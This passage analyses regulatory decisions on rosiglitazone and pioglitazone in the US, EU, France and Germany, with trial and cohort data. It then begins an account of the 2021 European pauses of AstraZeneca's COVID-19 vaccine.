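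The trial's passing result was weaker evidence than it seemed. Patients had fewer events than planned, and the main outcome combined heart attacks with other hospital admissions, which could hide an effect on heart attacks alone. The trial was also open-label, so doctors and patients knew who was taking rosiglitazone. This could have influenced whom doctors sent to hospital and which events they reported. An independent committee judged the events without knowing the treatment, but it saw only the events sent to it. Thomas Marciniak, a reviewer at the FDA, said the agency would have found the protocol unacceptable had it reviewed it beforehand.

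For heart attacks alone, RECORD's hazard ratio was 1.14, with an interval from 0.80 to 1.63. The interval is compatible with both no effect and the 28% and 43% increases in Nissen and Wolski's two meta-analyses. RECORD therefore did not contradict them, though many people cited it as if it did. It also confirmed that rosiglitazone causes heart failure, with a hazard ratio of 2.10.

The other new study in June 2010 came from David Graham, the FDA epidemiologist who had reviewed troglitazone's liver failures, and his colleagues. They compared rosiglitazone with pioglitazone in the records of 227,571 Americans aged 65 or over on Medicare, the public insurance programme. Strokes, heart failure and deaths were more common on rosiglitazone. The combined rate of heart attack, stroke, heart failure and death was 18% higher. Heart attacks alone were only 6% more common, a difference that could have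 been due to chance. The records did not show who smoked or how long patients had had diabetes. After the publicity of 2007, doctors may also have chosen between the two drugs partly according to a patient's heart risk.

| Evidence | Patients and comparison | Heart attack | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nissen and Wolski, 2007 | 42 trials; other drugs or placebo | 1.43 (1.03–1.98) | Cardiovascular: 1.64 (0.98–2.74) |
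| Nissen and Wolski, 2010 | 56 trials; other drugs or placebo | 1.28 (1.02–1.63) | Cardiovascular: 1.03 (0.78–1.36) |
| FDA, rosiglitazone, 2010 | 52 trials; other drugs or placebo | 1.80 (1.03–3.25) | Cardiovascular: 1.46 (0.60–3.77) |
| FDA, pioglitazone, 2010 | 29 trials; other drugs or placebo | 0.91 (0.53–1.53) | Cardiovascular: 1.18 (0.60–2.34) |
| RECORD | 4,447 patients; metformin with a sulfonylurea | 1.14 (0.80–1.63) | Cardiovascular: 0.84 (0.59–1.18) |
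| Graham cohort | 227,571 patients; pioglitazone | 1.06 (0.96–1.18) | Any cause: significantly higher |

The figures are odds ratios for the meta-analyses and hazard ratios for RECORD and the cohort. The two measures are nearly equal when events are rare.

The studies pointed to different harms. The meta-analyses pointed to more heart attacks, though not to more deaths once RECORD was included, while the cohort pointed to more deaths with no clear increase in heart attacks. Other work was more reassuring. In BARI 2D, a trial of people with diabetes and heart disease, patients who took rosiglitazone had somewhat fewer heart attacks than those on no glitazone, after the researchers adjusted for recorded differences such as how long patients had had diabetes. But doctors had chosen who got the drug, so unrecorded differences may explain the result.

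To settle the matter, researchers needed a far larger trial comparing rosiglitazone with pioglitazone. GSK had begun one, TIDE, which aimed to enroll 16,000 patients. GSK calculated that detecting a 30% difference between the two drugs with 90% probability would take about 630 heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. RECORD had recorded 319 such events, and the FDA's 52 trials had 109. By July 2010 TIDE had enrolled 1,332 patients and was adding 84 a week, a rate at which enrollment would have taken over three more years, but the FDA then stopped it from enrolling more patients.

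### The European suspension

In March 2010 the CHMP still thought that rosiglitazone's benefits outweighed its risks, and it recommended renewing the licence for five years. The update by Nissen and Wolski and the Graham study came out on 28 June, and on 9 July the European Commission started an Article 20 review. Before the CHMP reached its decision, Britain's MHRA said that the drug "no longer has a place on the UK market", according to *BMJ Recommends Pulling Avandia*.

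The CHMP called the increase in heart risk "modest" but noted that a modest increase matters when the underlying risk is high. If 1% of patients would have a heart attack each year without the drug, a 28% increase means about 28 extra heart attacks a year for every 10,000 patients. Everyone with type 2 diabetes already has a raised risk of heart disease, so the committee saw no way to identify a group of patients for whom the drug would be safe.

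It also saw little benefit from rosiglitazone that other drugs could not provide. Its diabetes advisers agreed that the drug had no unique benefit over pioglitazone and could not identify any subgroup of patients better suited to it. Doctors also had classes of diabetes drug that had not existed in 2000.

The EMA then checked whether doctors were following the limits already in place. It looked at the records of British general practices from April 2008, when a new heart warning took effect, to November 2009. About 8% of patients on rosiglitazone had heart failure or another heart condition that should have ruled the drug out. Another 9% had a type of coronary disease that the licence did not exclude. In September GSK offered to make rosiglitazone available only on restricted prescription and only in combination with metformin. The committee thought such measures could not "practically or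 realistically" work.

On 22 September it recommended suspension, and the Commission made the recommendation binding on 3 December. To get the suspension lifted, GSK would have to identify a group of patients for whom the benefits clearly outweighed the risks.

### The American restriction

The FDA had been divided over rosiglitazone since 2007. That October, its Office of Surveillance and Epidemiology, which tracks the safety of drugs on the market, argued for withdrawal. It conceded that the harm was unproven but thought it serious enough to outweigh the doubt. The Office of New Drugs, which handles approvals, thought the evidence too weak for withdrawal and wanted a stronger label and a new trial. Janet Woodcock, the head of the drug centre, sided with the Office of New Drugs and added a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on an American label. Neither office had changed its view by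 2010.

The outside advisers were divided too. Of the 33 members who met in July 2010, 12 voted for withdrawal, 10 for restricted access with stronger warnings, 7 for stronger warnings alone and 3 for no change, while one abstained, according to Cardiovascular Business' *NEJM*. If the votes are ordered from strictest to mildest, the middle one is among the 10 for restricted access, the option Woodcock chose. Pink Sheet's *Anatomy Of The Avandia Decision* (2010) described the outcome as splitting the difference between the FDA's two offices.

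The FDA restricted rosiglitazone through a REMS, a set of binding conditions on prescribing. New patients could get the drug only if other drugs did not control their diabetes and they and their doctors had decided against pioglitazone for medical reasons. Current users could continue if they seemed to be benefiting and acknowledged the risk. Doctors had to certify that each patient qualified. The FDA also ordered GSK to have independent experts re-examine RECORD patient by patient, and it ended the TIDE trial. To continue TIDE, researchers would have had to warn volunteers that rosiglitazone might be worse for the heart than pioglitazone, and the FDA did not think the trial's potential benefit to public health justified continuing it.

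Woodcock, Sharfstein and Hamburg (2010) explained the decision in *Regulatory Action on Rosiglitazone*. They argued that a label change would not be enough because doctors don't always read new warnings. They also argued that withdrawal would go too far, because the evidence of harm was "concerning, but it is not definitive", and some patients with severe diabetes could not take pioglitazone or had good reason to avoid it. The FDA had just announced that it was investigating a possible link between pioglitazone and bladder cancer, so a patient who had already had that cancer might prefer rosiglitazone. They saw value in keeping some flexibility because the class had only two drugs and there was much uncertainty about both.

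### Same science, different powers?

Margaret Hamburg, the FDA's commissioner, said the two agencies had "evaluated the same evidence and reached similar conclusions", and that their different approaches partly reflected different tools (Healio, *FDA restricts rosiglitazone use*, 2010). EMA officials also attributed the difference to the agencies' legal tools. An EMA spokesperson added that the FDA had no power of suspension like Europe's, according to *Rosiglitazone suspended in Europe* (2010).

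This is partly true. Evidence this uncertain would probably not have counted as the imminent hazard required for an immediate suspension in the United States, and if GSK had resisted a withdrawal, the FDA would have faced a hearing. The FDA could also restrict the drug through a REMS, an option it did not have when it was dealing with troglitazone, so it had less reason to withdraw rosiglitazone.

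But the FDA had removed troglitazone simply by asking the company to withdraw it, and it could have asked GSK to do the same with rosiglitazone. According to Cardiovascular Business' *Avandia stays in U.S. market with restrictions; EU seeks to shelve*, Woodcock gave three reasons in an internal memorandum for restricting the drug instead of removing it. The reasons, none of which concerned legal powers, were that the data conflicted, that some patients might need a glitazone other than pioglitazone, and that some current users might want to stay on the drug once they knew the risk.

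The legal explanation is even weaker for Europe. The Commission had asked the CHMP whether to maintain, vary, suspend or revoke the licences, so tighter conditions were an option. The committee considered GSK's proposals and rejected them as impractical, not unlawful. Its advisers had similarly thought that compulsory heart tests before prescribing would be a very high hurdle, and that limiting the drug to hospital specialists would go against the move of diabetes care to family doctors.

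Hans-Georg Eichler, the EMA's senior medical officer, argued instead that rosiglitazone was "already very much restricted in Europe". That explains why Europe had fewer mild steps left to take, but not why it suspended the drug. The new American conditions were much stricter than the old European ones, so the EMA could have tightened its own rules to match.

The British records don't settle this either. They showed that some doctors ignored label warnings, which the FDA also believed and gave as its reason for going beyond a label change. But they couldn't show how often doctors would break a rule requiring them to certify each patient. Even perfect compliance would have removed only the 8% of users who had a contraindication, which would have made little difference if the other 92% were also better off on a different drug, as the CHMP believed.

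Pouwels and van Grootheest point out that a REMS implies that the benefits exceed the risks for the patients who still get the drug, whereas the EMA had concluded that it could not identify any such patients. On this reading, the agencies disagreed about the benefit-risk balance itself, and discussion of their legal tools obscured this.

The objection is largely right, but the two agencies agreed on more than it suggests. Woodcock, Sharfstein and Hamburg conceded that no predefined group of patients was known to do better on rosiglitazone than on pioglitazone. The EMA treated the lack of such a group as grounds for suspension and made GSK responsible for finding one. The FDA thought that individual patients might still have good reasons to take the drug, and left the choice to them and their doctors. The agencies disagreed mostly about what to do when nobody can show who benefits, and how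 much weight to give an informed patient's choice.

They also described the risk differently. Kristina Dunder, who led the CHMP's work on the drug, put the increase in cardiovascular events at 20% to 40%. The CHMP concluded that rosiglitazone exposed patients to more cardiovascular harm, whereas Woodcock called the evidence of ischaemic risk "not robust or consistent" in her memorandum. In terms of the threshold rule, the EMA seems to have thought harm somewhat more probable than Woodcock did, and to have valued keeping the drug less. Because the case was so close, either difference could have changed the decision.

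The dispute inside the FDA is the best evidence against the claim that regulators decided differently because their legal powers differed. The two FDA offices worked under the same law, for the same patients and with the same data, yet one of them wanted to take the action the EMA took. If the safety office had made the final decision, the United States might have withdrawn rosiglitazone in 2007, three years before Europe acted.

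Pouwels and van Grootheest argue that the uncertainty in 2010 was about as great as in 2007, when both agencies could still wait for RECORD. By September 2010, RECORD had finished without resolving that uncertainty, and TIDE was on hold. Waiting was therefore harder to defend, which may explain why both agencies acted that year.

The two decisions differed less for patients than the words "suspended" and "restricted" suggest. Nissen said the drug was "essentially off the market" in the United States because so few people would meet the conditions (The Hospitalist). He was nearly right, since only a few thousand patients enrolled in the restricted programme, according to AJMC. But Sidney Wolfe of Public Citizen, who had campaigned against troglitazone, argued in *FDA’s Decision Not to Take Diabetes Drug Avandia Off the Market* that the FDA should have banned a drug that no study had found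 safer than pioglitazone. He noted that American pharmacies had filled 9 million prescriptions for it since Public Citizen first urged a ban.

### What later evidence showed

The Duke Clinical Research Institute re-examined the RECORD trial's records and largely confirmed the original result. It found no significant difference between rosiglitazone and the older drugs in the combined risk of heart attack, stroke and death from cardiovascular or unknown causes, according to The Medical Letter's *In Brief*. In June 2013 an FDA panel voted to loosen the restrictions, and in November the agency removed the limits on prescribing. It said the new review gave "adequate assurance" that the signal of heart risk no longer justified them (BioCentury's *FDA easing Avandia restrictions* (2013)). In December 2015 the FDA ended the REMS, leaving Avandia and its generic versions approved without special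 restrictions (FDA (2015)).

Nissen called the 2013 decision "regulatory hubris". The re-examination of RECORD addressed one serious criticism, that biased reporting had distorted the count of events. But it added no patients to the trial, and the original confidence interval for heart attacks had extended to a 63% increase. RECORD also compared rosiglitazone with metformin and sulfonylureas, while the strongest argument against the drug in 2010 was that pioglitazone served the same purpose with less risk. TIDE was the only trial designed to test that argument, and the FDA had ended it.

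In 2020 the BMJ published *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data*, a reanalysis by Joshua Wallach and colleagues that used patient-level data from GSK's trials. The odds of a combined outcome of heart attack, heart failure or death were 33% higher on rosiglitazone (odds ratio 1.33, interval 1.09 to 1.61). Much of that increase came from heart failure, where the odds were 54% higher. For heart attacks the odds ratio was 1.17 (interval 0.92 to 1.51). The clearest harm was therefore heart failure, which both agencies had known about from early on. Any increase in heart attacks is probably smaller than the 43% estimated in 2007.

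Rosiglitazone did not return to the European market. The re-examination of RECORD made the drug look less dangerous, but it did not identify a group of patients who needed it, which was the EMA's condition for lifting the suspension. GSK later chose not to apply to renew the European licence, which expired (EMA), so the temporary suspension became permanent in effect. In the United States the drug had kept its approval, so the FDA could relax its restrictions on its own initiative when the evidence improved.

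## Pioglitazone: stopped in France and kept on the European market in 2011

The EMA suspended rosiglitazone in 2010 partly because patients could take pioglitazone instead. That left pioglitazone, which Takeda sold as Actos, as the only glitazone on the European market. In June 2011 France stopped its use over a risk of bladder cancer, although the drug had a single EU-wide licence and the EMA was still reviewing the same risk. In July the EMA's human medicines committee, the CHMP, recommended keeping it on the market.

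### Warning signs before 2011

The first sign of a bladder risk came before the drug's approval, when male rats developed bladder tumours in lifetime studies. Takeda argued that crystals in the rats' acidic urine had irritated the bladder, and that this would not happen in people. But its own follow-up experiment found abnormal growth of the bladder lining that did not necessarily occur alongside crystals, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report for Actos, Glustin, Competact, Glubrava, Tandemact* (2011).

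Trials in people suggested that pioglitazone might raise the risk of bladder cancer, but there were few cases. In two three-year trials, 16 of 3,656 patients on pioglitazone had bladder cancer, compared with 5 of 3,679 on a placebo or an older drug. Because a drug is unlikely to cause bladder cancer within a year, the cases were also counted without patients who had taken the trial drug for less than a year at diagnosis. That left six cases on pioglitazone and two in the comparison groups.

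Takeda had also agreed to run a ten-year cohort study at Kaiser Permanente Northern California, an American health plan. The five-year results covered 193,099 people with diabetes. People who had ever taken pioglitazone did not have a significantly higher risk of bladder cancer than those who had never taken it (hazard ratio 1.2, confidence interval 0.9 to 1.5), but people who had taken it for over two years did (hazard ratio 1.4, confidence interval 1.03 to 2.0).

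In early 2011, reports of bladder cancer increased in the United States, and seven new cases came from France. The European Commission started an Article 20 review on 16 March. The French medicines agency, Afssaps, had already asked the national health insurance fund for a separate study. Afssaps warned doctors about the risk in April, while it waited for the results.

### The French cohort

The fund's researchers linked reimbursement claims to hospital records for 1,491,060 people aged 40 to 79 who had filled a prescription for a diabetes drug in 2006, and followed them to the end of 2009. They counted 155,535 of these people as exposed, meaning they had filled at least two pioglitazone prescriptions within six months (Neumann, Weill and colleagues, 2012, *Pioglitazone and risk of bladder cancer among diabetic patients in France*). There were 175 bladder cancers among the exposed patients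 and 1,841 among the rest.

After adjustment for age, sex and other diabetes drugs, the rate of bladder cancer was 22% higher among patients taking pioglitazone. The risk seemed to grow with longer use and larger total doses.

| Group | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| All exposed patients | 1.22 (1.05–1.43) |
| Under 12 months of use | 1.05 (0.82–1.36) |
| 12 to 23 months | 1.34 (1.02–1.75) |
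| 24 months or more | 1.36 (1.04–1.79) |
| Total dose of 28,000 mg or more | 1.75 (1.22–2.50) |
| Men | 1.28 (1.09–1.51) |
| Women | 0.78 (0.44–1.37) |

A patient taking 30 mg a day, a common dose, reaches 28,000 mg in about two and a half years. The result for women is weak evidence because only 13 exposed women had bladder cancer.

The absolute increase was small. The raw rates were 49.4 cases per 100,000 patient-years on pioglitazone and 42.8 without it, a difference of 6.6 (a patient-year is one patient followed for one year). But pioglitazone patients were about two years younger on average, so the raw difference is too low. If the hazard ratio of 1.22 is right, these patients would have had about 40.5 cases per 100,000 patient-years without the drug, so the excess was about 9. Takeda used the Kaiser results to estimate an excess of 10 for the EU, which the CHMP accepted as a crude figure.

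The FDA published a much higher figure, 27.5 extra cases per 100,000 patient-years. It applies only to people who had taken pioglitazone for more than a year, and it is 40% of 68.8, the rate among Kaiser patients who never took the drug. The French researchers also counted fewer cancers because they required evidence of fairly aggressive hospital treatment. The two figures are therefore compatible.

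Afssaps estimated that about 230,000 people in France were taking pioglitazone. At 9 extra cases per 100,000 patients a year, that is about 20 extra cancers a year, mostly in older patients. At the background rates Afssaps gave its advisers, a 22% increase adds fewer than 2 cases per 100,000 patients a year among those under 50 and about 46 among those over 70.

The study's main weakness was that the databases did not record smoking, a major cause of bladder cancer. Neumann and colleagues replied that pioglitazone users had fewer hospital diagnoses related to tobacco and less head and neck cancer (hazard ratio 0.85, interval 0.73 to 0.99). If they smoked less than other patients, the drug's true effect would be larger than 22%. This is reasonable, and adjusting for smoking changed almost nothing in the Kaiser study, which did have smoking data. But the head and neck result also suggests that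 the two groups differed in ways the adjustment had missed, and that 15% difference is not much smaller than the 22% found for bladder cancer. When the researchers excluded patients already taking pioglitazone in early 2006, the hazard ratio for bladder cancer was 1.17 and no longer statistically significant (interval 0.94 to 1.47).

### How France stopped an EU-licensed drug

Only the Commission could revoke the licences, so France used the emergency power of member states. On 9 June 2011 Afssaps suspended the use of Actos in France, along with Competact, which combines pioglitazone with metformin. The licences stayed in force, and the European Medicines Agency's *Update on ongoing European review of pioglitazone–containing medicines* (2011) said the French suspension would last until the European review was finished.

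French doctors had to stop prescribing the drug at once. Patients had until 11 July to see their doctor, because stopping treatment abruptly could raise their blood sugar. After that date pharmacies no longer stocked it, according to Afssaps' *Suspension de l'utilisation en France des médicaments antidiabétiques contenant de la pioglitazone* (2011). Takeda withdrew both products from the French market at the agency's request.

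It is unclear why this was an emergency. The CHMP was due to discuss the French results within two weeks, and it gave its opinion in July. At about 20 extra cancers a year, waiting six weeks would have meant two or three more, and patients could get the drug for most of that time anyway. Afssaps probably acted because it had made up its mind about the drug and did not want doctors to keep prescribing it.

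### The four responses

| Authority | Date in 2011 | New patients | Patients already taking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afssaps (France) | 9 June | No prescriptions | Change treatment by 11 July |
| BfArM (Germany) | 10 June | Advice not to start anyone on it for now | Should not stop without seeing a doctor |
| FDA (United States) | 15 June | Label warning; not for patients with active bladder cancer, caution after past bladder cancer | Same warning |
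| CHMP (EU) | July | Not for patients with current or past bladder cancer, or with uninvestigated visible blood in the urine | Same exclusions; doctors review treatment after three to six months and regularly afterwards |

In Germany, pioglitazone stayed on sale, but the regulator, BfArM, recommended that doctors start no new patients on it for the time being. This recommendation appears in Takeda's *Wichtige Sicherheitsinformation zu pioglitazonhaltigen Präparaten* (2011), a letter sent to doctors on 10 June, whose text BfArM had agreed. Two sources wrongly report that Germany went further. ANSM's *De nouvelles études confirment l’augmentation du risque de cancer de la vessie* (2012), a notice from Afssaps's successor, states that Germany took the same decision as France. *Pioglitazone and bladder cancer risk*, a later meta-analysis, also lists Germany among the countries that suspended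 the drug.

The FDA had somewhat different evidence. It based its warning on the Kaiser results and had not yet reviewed the French cohort study in detail. France and the CHMP make a better comparison because both had examined that study closely.

### France's reasons

Afssaps' announcement, *Use of Medications Containing Pioglitazone (Actos®, Competact®) Suspended* (2011), called the increase in bladder cancer "slight", but the agency's licensing committee ruled that the "risk/benefit ratio for this product was now unfavourable". The announcement did not explain how such a small risk could outweigh the benefits.

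Afssaps' *Pioglitazone et cancer de la vessie* (2011), the minutes of a meeting two days earlier, gives more detail. The agency had asked seven diabetes specialists what it should do if the cohort confirmed an increase of about 20%. They did not accept that pioglitazone protected the heart, because the large trial that had suggested this showed a benefit only on a secondary measure. They also listed the drug's other harms, including weight gain, fractures and heart failure. So its benefits outweighed its harms by only a fairly small margin even before the cancer risk was considered.

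Even so, five of the seven wanted to keep the drug, but only for the much smaller group of patients whose blood sugar no other drug could control. Specialists would start the treatment, and doctors would stop it after six months if it had not worked well enough. The other two wanted immediate withdrawal, even if the risk was small. So did the patients' representative, who stressed how badly the public would react to a medicine that carried a cancer risk.

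The cohort's estimate of 22% was almost exactly what the specialists had assumed, yet the licensing committee voted for suspension. Its chairman, Daniel Vittecoq, describing the meeting in Le Quotidien du Médecin's *L’AFSSAPS suspend l’utilisation de la pioglitazone*, praised the study's quality and mentioned the patients' distress and their wish for a suspension. He did not explain why the committee had gone further than most of the specialists advised.

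Some contemporaries thought the agency was also under pressure from the recent scandal over benfluorex (Mediator), a diabetes drug that damaged heart valves and that French authorities had left on the market until 2009. Prescrire (2011), an independent French drug bulletin that had opposed pioglitazone from the start, wrote that the agency was beginning to learn from the scandal.

### The CHMP's reasons

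The CHMP agreed with France about the risk. In June it found that the French cohort had "several methodological limitations", but in its final report it called the findings generally robust and accepted that pioglitazone slightly increased the risk of bladder cancer. It also had a pooled analysis of randomised trials, in which 19 of 12,506 patients on pioglitazone and 7 of 10,212 others had bladder cancer. The rate was about twice as high with pioglitazone, but because there were so few cases, a rough 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.9 to 5.3.

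The committee disagreed about the benefits. On the advice of its diabetes experts, it concluded that some patients "cannot be adequately treated by other treatments", according to the European Medicines Agency, and that the benefits outweighed the risks for patients who responded to the drug. It saw no way to narrow the approved uses further. Instead it told doctors to choose patients carefully, check them for risk factors for bladder cancer, and stop the drug in those who did not benefit enough. Most of this resembles what the majority of the French specialists had proposed in June.

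The committee relied on doctors' compliance with pioglitazone, although it had refused to do so with rosiglitazone when GSK offered similar restrictions ten months earlier. It mattered much less if some doctors ignored the conditions for pioglitazone, which might have caused about 9 extra cases of bladder cancer per 100,000 patients a year, compared with some 280 extra heart attacks for rosiglitazone. Pioglitazone had also become harder to replace, because the suspension of rosiglitazone left patients who needed a glitazone with no other choice.

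In terms of the threshold rule, France and the CHMP had nearly the same view of the probability and size of the harm but differed over the benefit of keeping the drug. France kept its position after seeing the CHMP's opinion, so later information doesn't explain the disagreement either.

### After the European decision

In October 2011 the French government told parliament that the ban would remain and that French representatives would try to persuade the other member states to withdraw pioglitazone throughout the EU (Assemblée nationale, *Question écrite n° 111602*). The CHMP still confirmed that month, in a clarification requested by the Commission, that pioglitazone was a valid option when metformin was unsuitable or had not worked well enough (European Medicines Agency, 2011).

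French health insurance stopped paying for pioglitazone on 1 December 2011. In June 2012, a year after the suspension, the drug was still off the French market, although European regulators had decided in 2011 to keep it on the European market.

Germany came closer to France's position. According to BfArM's *Dear Doctor Letter (Rote-Hand-Brief) on medicinal products containing pioglitazone (Actos®, Competact®, Tandemact®)*, German doctors received the CHMP's new contraindications and warnings in August 2011, but BfArM continued to advise against starting new patients on the drug.

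German public health insurance had stopped covering pioglitazone on 1 April 2011, before the French results came out. The reasons were heart failure, heart attacks, fractures and a possible risk of bladder cancer, according to KV Mecklenburg-Vorpommern (2011), a regional association of insurance doctors. The German diabetes society (Deutsche Diabetes Gesellschaft) had objected in *Verordnungsausschluß von Pioglitazon zu Lasten der GKV* (2010) that some patients benefited from the drug and had no equivalent alternative.

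Unlike an emergency suspension, these payment decisions can outlast the Commission's decision, because each country chooses what its health insurance covers. Few patients will take a licensed drug that their insurance does not cover.

### Later evidence on bladder cancer

In its June 2012 notice, ANSM argued that new studies supported the French decision. In the strongest, which used British general practice records, the rate of bladder cancer was 1.83 times as high on pioglitazone (interval 1.10 to 3.05). Several other studies in the notice were inconclusive, including a Takeda-sponsored comparison of pioglitazone with insulin (ratio 0.92, interval 0.63 to 1.33).

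The two long-term studies that regulators had been waiting for were more reassuring. The Kaiser researchers followed their patients until December 2012, by which time 34,181 had taken pioglitazone, according to the review *Thiazolidinediones*. Their final analysis, published in 2015, gave a hazard ratio of 1.06 (interval 0.89 to 1.26), so the early sign of a risk in this cohort had mostly faded.

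The CHMP had asked Takeda for a pan-European study, and Korhonen (2016) reported the results. The researchers matched pioglitazone users with similar patients in two ways, which gave hazard ratios of 0.99 (interval 0.75 to 1.30) and 1.00 (interval 0.83 to 1.21). The risk did not rise with dose or duration. For more than four years of use the hazard ratio was 0.86, but the interval ran from 0.44 to 1.66, so the study could not exclude the 36% increase that the French researchers had found after two years. Average follow-up was only about three years, which is short for a cancer study.

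A true increase of between 5% and 21% would fit both the French cohort and the more precise of the two European estimates. At the French background rate, that would be about two to nine extra cases per 100,000 patient-years. However, another large cohort study published in 2016 found a hazard ratio of 1.63 for pioglitazone (interval 1.22 to 2.19) and no increase for rosiglitazone. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 1.63 and 1.00, so at least one of these studies probably compared groups of patients who differed in ways the researchers had not fully measured.

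## AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine: national pauses against European advice in 2021

France acted alone in 2011 when it stopped the use of pioglitazone before the EMA had finished its review. In March 2021, 17 of the 27 EU member states stopped giving some or all of their AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine in little over a week, because some recipients had developed blood clots. The EMA advised them to keep using it.

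AstraZeneca had developed the vaccine with the University of Oxford and held an EU-wide licence for its use in adults, which the pauses did not change. Governments had bought the vaccine jointly but were giving it through their own vaccination programmes, so a government could halt its use by no longer offering it, without using the emergency power that France had used against pioglitazone.

### From one batch to 17 countries

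On 8 March, Austria announced that it had stopped using one batch after a 49-year-old nurse died of severe clotting problems, according to The East African's *Denmark suspends use of AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clot fears* (2021). The batch's one million doses had gone to 17 EU countries. By 9 March, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Luxembourg had also stopped using it, according to Oakes's *EMA offers reassurance on AZ vaccine, while some European authorities pause* (2021). The EMA thought a defect in the batch was unlikely.

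On Thursday 11 March, Denmark paused all use of the vaccine for 14 days after a recipient there developed clots and died. The Danish Health Authority described the pause as a precaution and said it was too early to tell whether the vaccine had caused the clots (*Vaccination with the COVID-19 vaccine from AstraZeneca is put on hold*, 2021). Norway and Iceland paused the same day. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) replied that doctors had reported 30 clotting events among nearly 5 million recipients in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), no more than in the general population (*COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca*, 2021). Britain's regulator, the MHRA, told people to keep getting vaccinated.

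Germany paused use of the vaccine on Monday 15 March, after its vaccine regulator, the Paul Ehrlich Institute, found seven cases of a very rare clot in the veins of the brain among 1.6 million recipients. Three of the patients had died. Italy, France and Spain paused the same day, according to Business Recorder's *Political role under fire in European AstraZeneca vaccine suspensions*. *Information and vaccine hesitancy* (Agosti, Toffolutti and colleagues, 2022) lists 17 member states that had paused by 16 March. The list includes Austria, which had said the evening before that it would continue using the vaccine, so the number of full pauses was probably a little lower.

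The EMA repeated its advice on 16 March. Two days later its safety committee, the PRAC, finished a preliminary review and again concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks. Emer Cooke, the head of the EMA, said each country now had to make its own decision (Oakes, 2021, *EMA judges AstraZeneca vaccine safe after blood clot investigation*). Most countries were using the vaccine again within about a week, but Denmark and Norway never restarted, according to *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022).

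### Two ways of counting clots

On 11 March the EMA compared the overall rate of blood clots in vaccine recipients with the rate in the general population. German officials looked at one rare kind of clot. By 18 March the EMA had done both comparisons, and it found no increase in clots overall but more cases of the rare kind than expected.

| What the EMA counted | Cases reported | Cases expected without the vaccine |
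|---|---|---|
| All clots, to 10 March (European Economic Area) | 30 among nearly 5 million recipients | At least as many |
| All clots, review of 18 March (with the UK) | 469; about 20 million people had received the vaccine | More than 469 |
| Clots in the veins that drain the brain, under-50s, within 14 days | 12 | 1.35 |
| Clots in many blood vessels at once, under-50s, within 14 days | 5 | Under 1 |

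The last two rows come from the European Medicines Agency's (EMA) statement of 18 March. Some of these cases were unusual because the patients also had low levels of platelets, the blood cells that help blood to clot. Most of the patients were women under 55, and the EMA found no similar excess in older recipients.

The excess of about 11 brain clots in younger people is only 2% of the 469 reports, so it could not be detected in a count of all clots. Anthony Harnden, deputy chairman of Britain's vaccination committee, said the UK had about 3,000 ordinary clots a month (Follain and Loh, 2021, *European health ministers to discuss AstraZeneca vaccine*).

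The count of all clots was also less reassuring than it sounded. *Interrupting vaccination policies can greatly spread SARS-CoV-2 and enhance mortality from COVID-19* (Faranda, Alberti and colleagues, 2021) cites a French estimate of 1,800 deep-vein clots per million people a year. At that rate, 5 million people would have about 345 in two weeks, but doctors had reported 30 clotting events among vaccine recipients. The expected number was lower than 345, because recipients were not a cross-section of the population and many had been vaccinated less than two weeks earlier. Still, the gap suggests that doctors were reporting only a small share of ordinary clots. If so, the vaccine could have doubled the number of clots and the reports would still have been "no higher" than expected.

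For the rare clots, by contrast, underreporting could only make an excess look smaller, because the expected figure of 1.35 is meant to cover every case, while the 12 are only those that doctors reported. Chance is not a plausible explanation either. With 1.35 cases expected, 12 or more would occur far less than once in a million tries. The 1.35 may be too low, because the EMA based it on figures from before the pandemic, and COVID-19 also causes clots. But even if the true background rate were three times as high, chance would produce 12 or more cases only about once in 1,000 tries.

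Britain had given the vaccine to about 11 million people, more than any EU country, but the MHRA saw little cause for concern. It put the rate of the rare syndrome at under one per million recipients, whereas Germany's seven brain clots amounted to 4.4 per million. EMA officials thought age was the most likely explanation, because Britain had mainly vaccinated older people. On that view, both rates were accurate for the people each country had vaccinated, but Britain's data included relatively few of the younger people at risk.

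### Did the states copy one another?

The order of events suggests that some governments followed others. Italy, France and Spain paused on the same day as Germany, after a series of phone calls between leaders. Business Recorder's sources said that the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, had called the Italian prime minister, Mario Draghi, to brief him. Draghi and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, then agreed that the measure was temporary and precautionary. A senior Italian health official called Italy's pause a political decision to stay in line with Germany. Spain's health minister said that a few serious cases had prompted Spain to join the other countries in taking this precaution.

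Outside experts also suspected that countries were copying one another. Ian Jones, a virologist at Reading University, compared the pauses to falling dominoes and doubted that any of the decisions had been independent. In *Why Countries Around the World Are Suspending Use of AstraZeneca's COVID-19 Vaccine* (Park, 2021), Anna Durbin, a professor of international health at Johns Hopkins, said that no country wanted to be the one that kept vaccinating and then learned that the side effects were real. Sweden's medicines agency was still defending the vaccine as ministers prepared to meet on 16 March, but by the end of that day Sweden was among the 17 countries that had paused its use.

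The rival account is that each country responded to new cases. Jens Spahn, the German health minister, called his decision "professional, not political", and a German government source denied that Berlin had put pressure on anyone. Germany's new evidence, seven brain clots, was a much stronger reason to stop than one death in Denmark. European authorities also share their reports through a common database, so several of them could react to the same cases on the same day without copying each other. The Danish Medicines Agency's *Status on the drug regulatory authorities’ investigation of blood clots* (2021), published on 18 March, explained that countries had paused because of rare clots with low platelets in younger, healthy people. The EMA confirmed this pattern the same day, but the Danish explanation came a week after Denmark's decision.

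New cases explain Germany's pause well and Denmark's fairly well. They don't explain Italy's nearly as well, given what an Italian official said. But Italy may have followed Germany partly because its officials thought the Paul Ehrlich Institute knew something important.

Belgium and Austria knew about the German cases and kept using the vaccine. The Belgian health minister, Frank Vandenbroucke, called it "a very good vaccine". Since governments responded differently to the same evidence, their readiness to pause must have mattered too. According to Jain and Lorgelly, the countries that paused were richer on average than those that did not, with a GDP per person of about $51,400 against $37,300, and scored higher on an index of democracy. They had also reported more new cases per person in January, though that difference could be due to chance. They were therefore not obviously the countries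 with the least to lose from a delay.

### Effects on uptake, trust and deaths

Many experts warned that the pauses would put people off vaccination. Paul Offit, an American vaccine specialist, told Park that halting a vaccine during a pandemic was a radical step, not a conservative one, because frightened people are hard to reassure.

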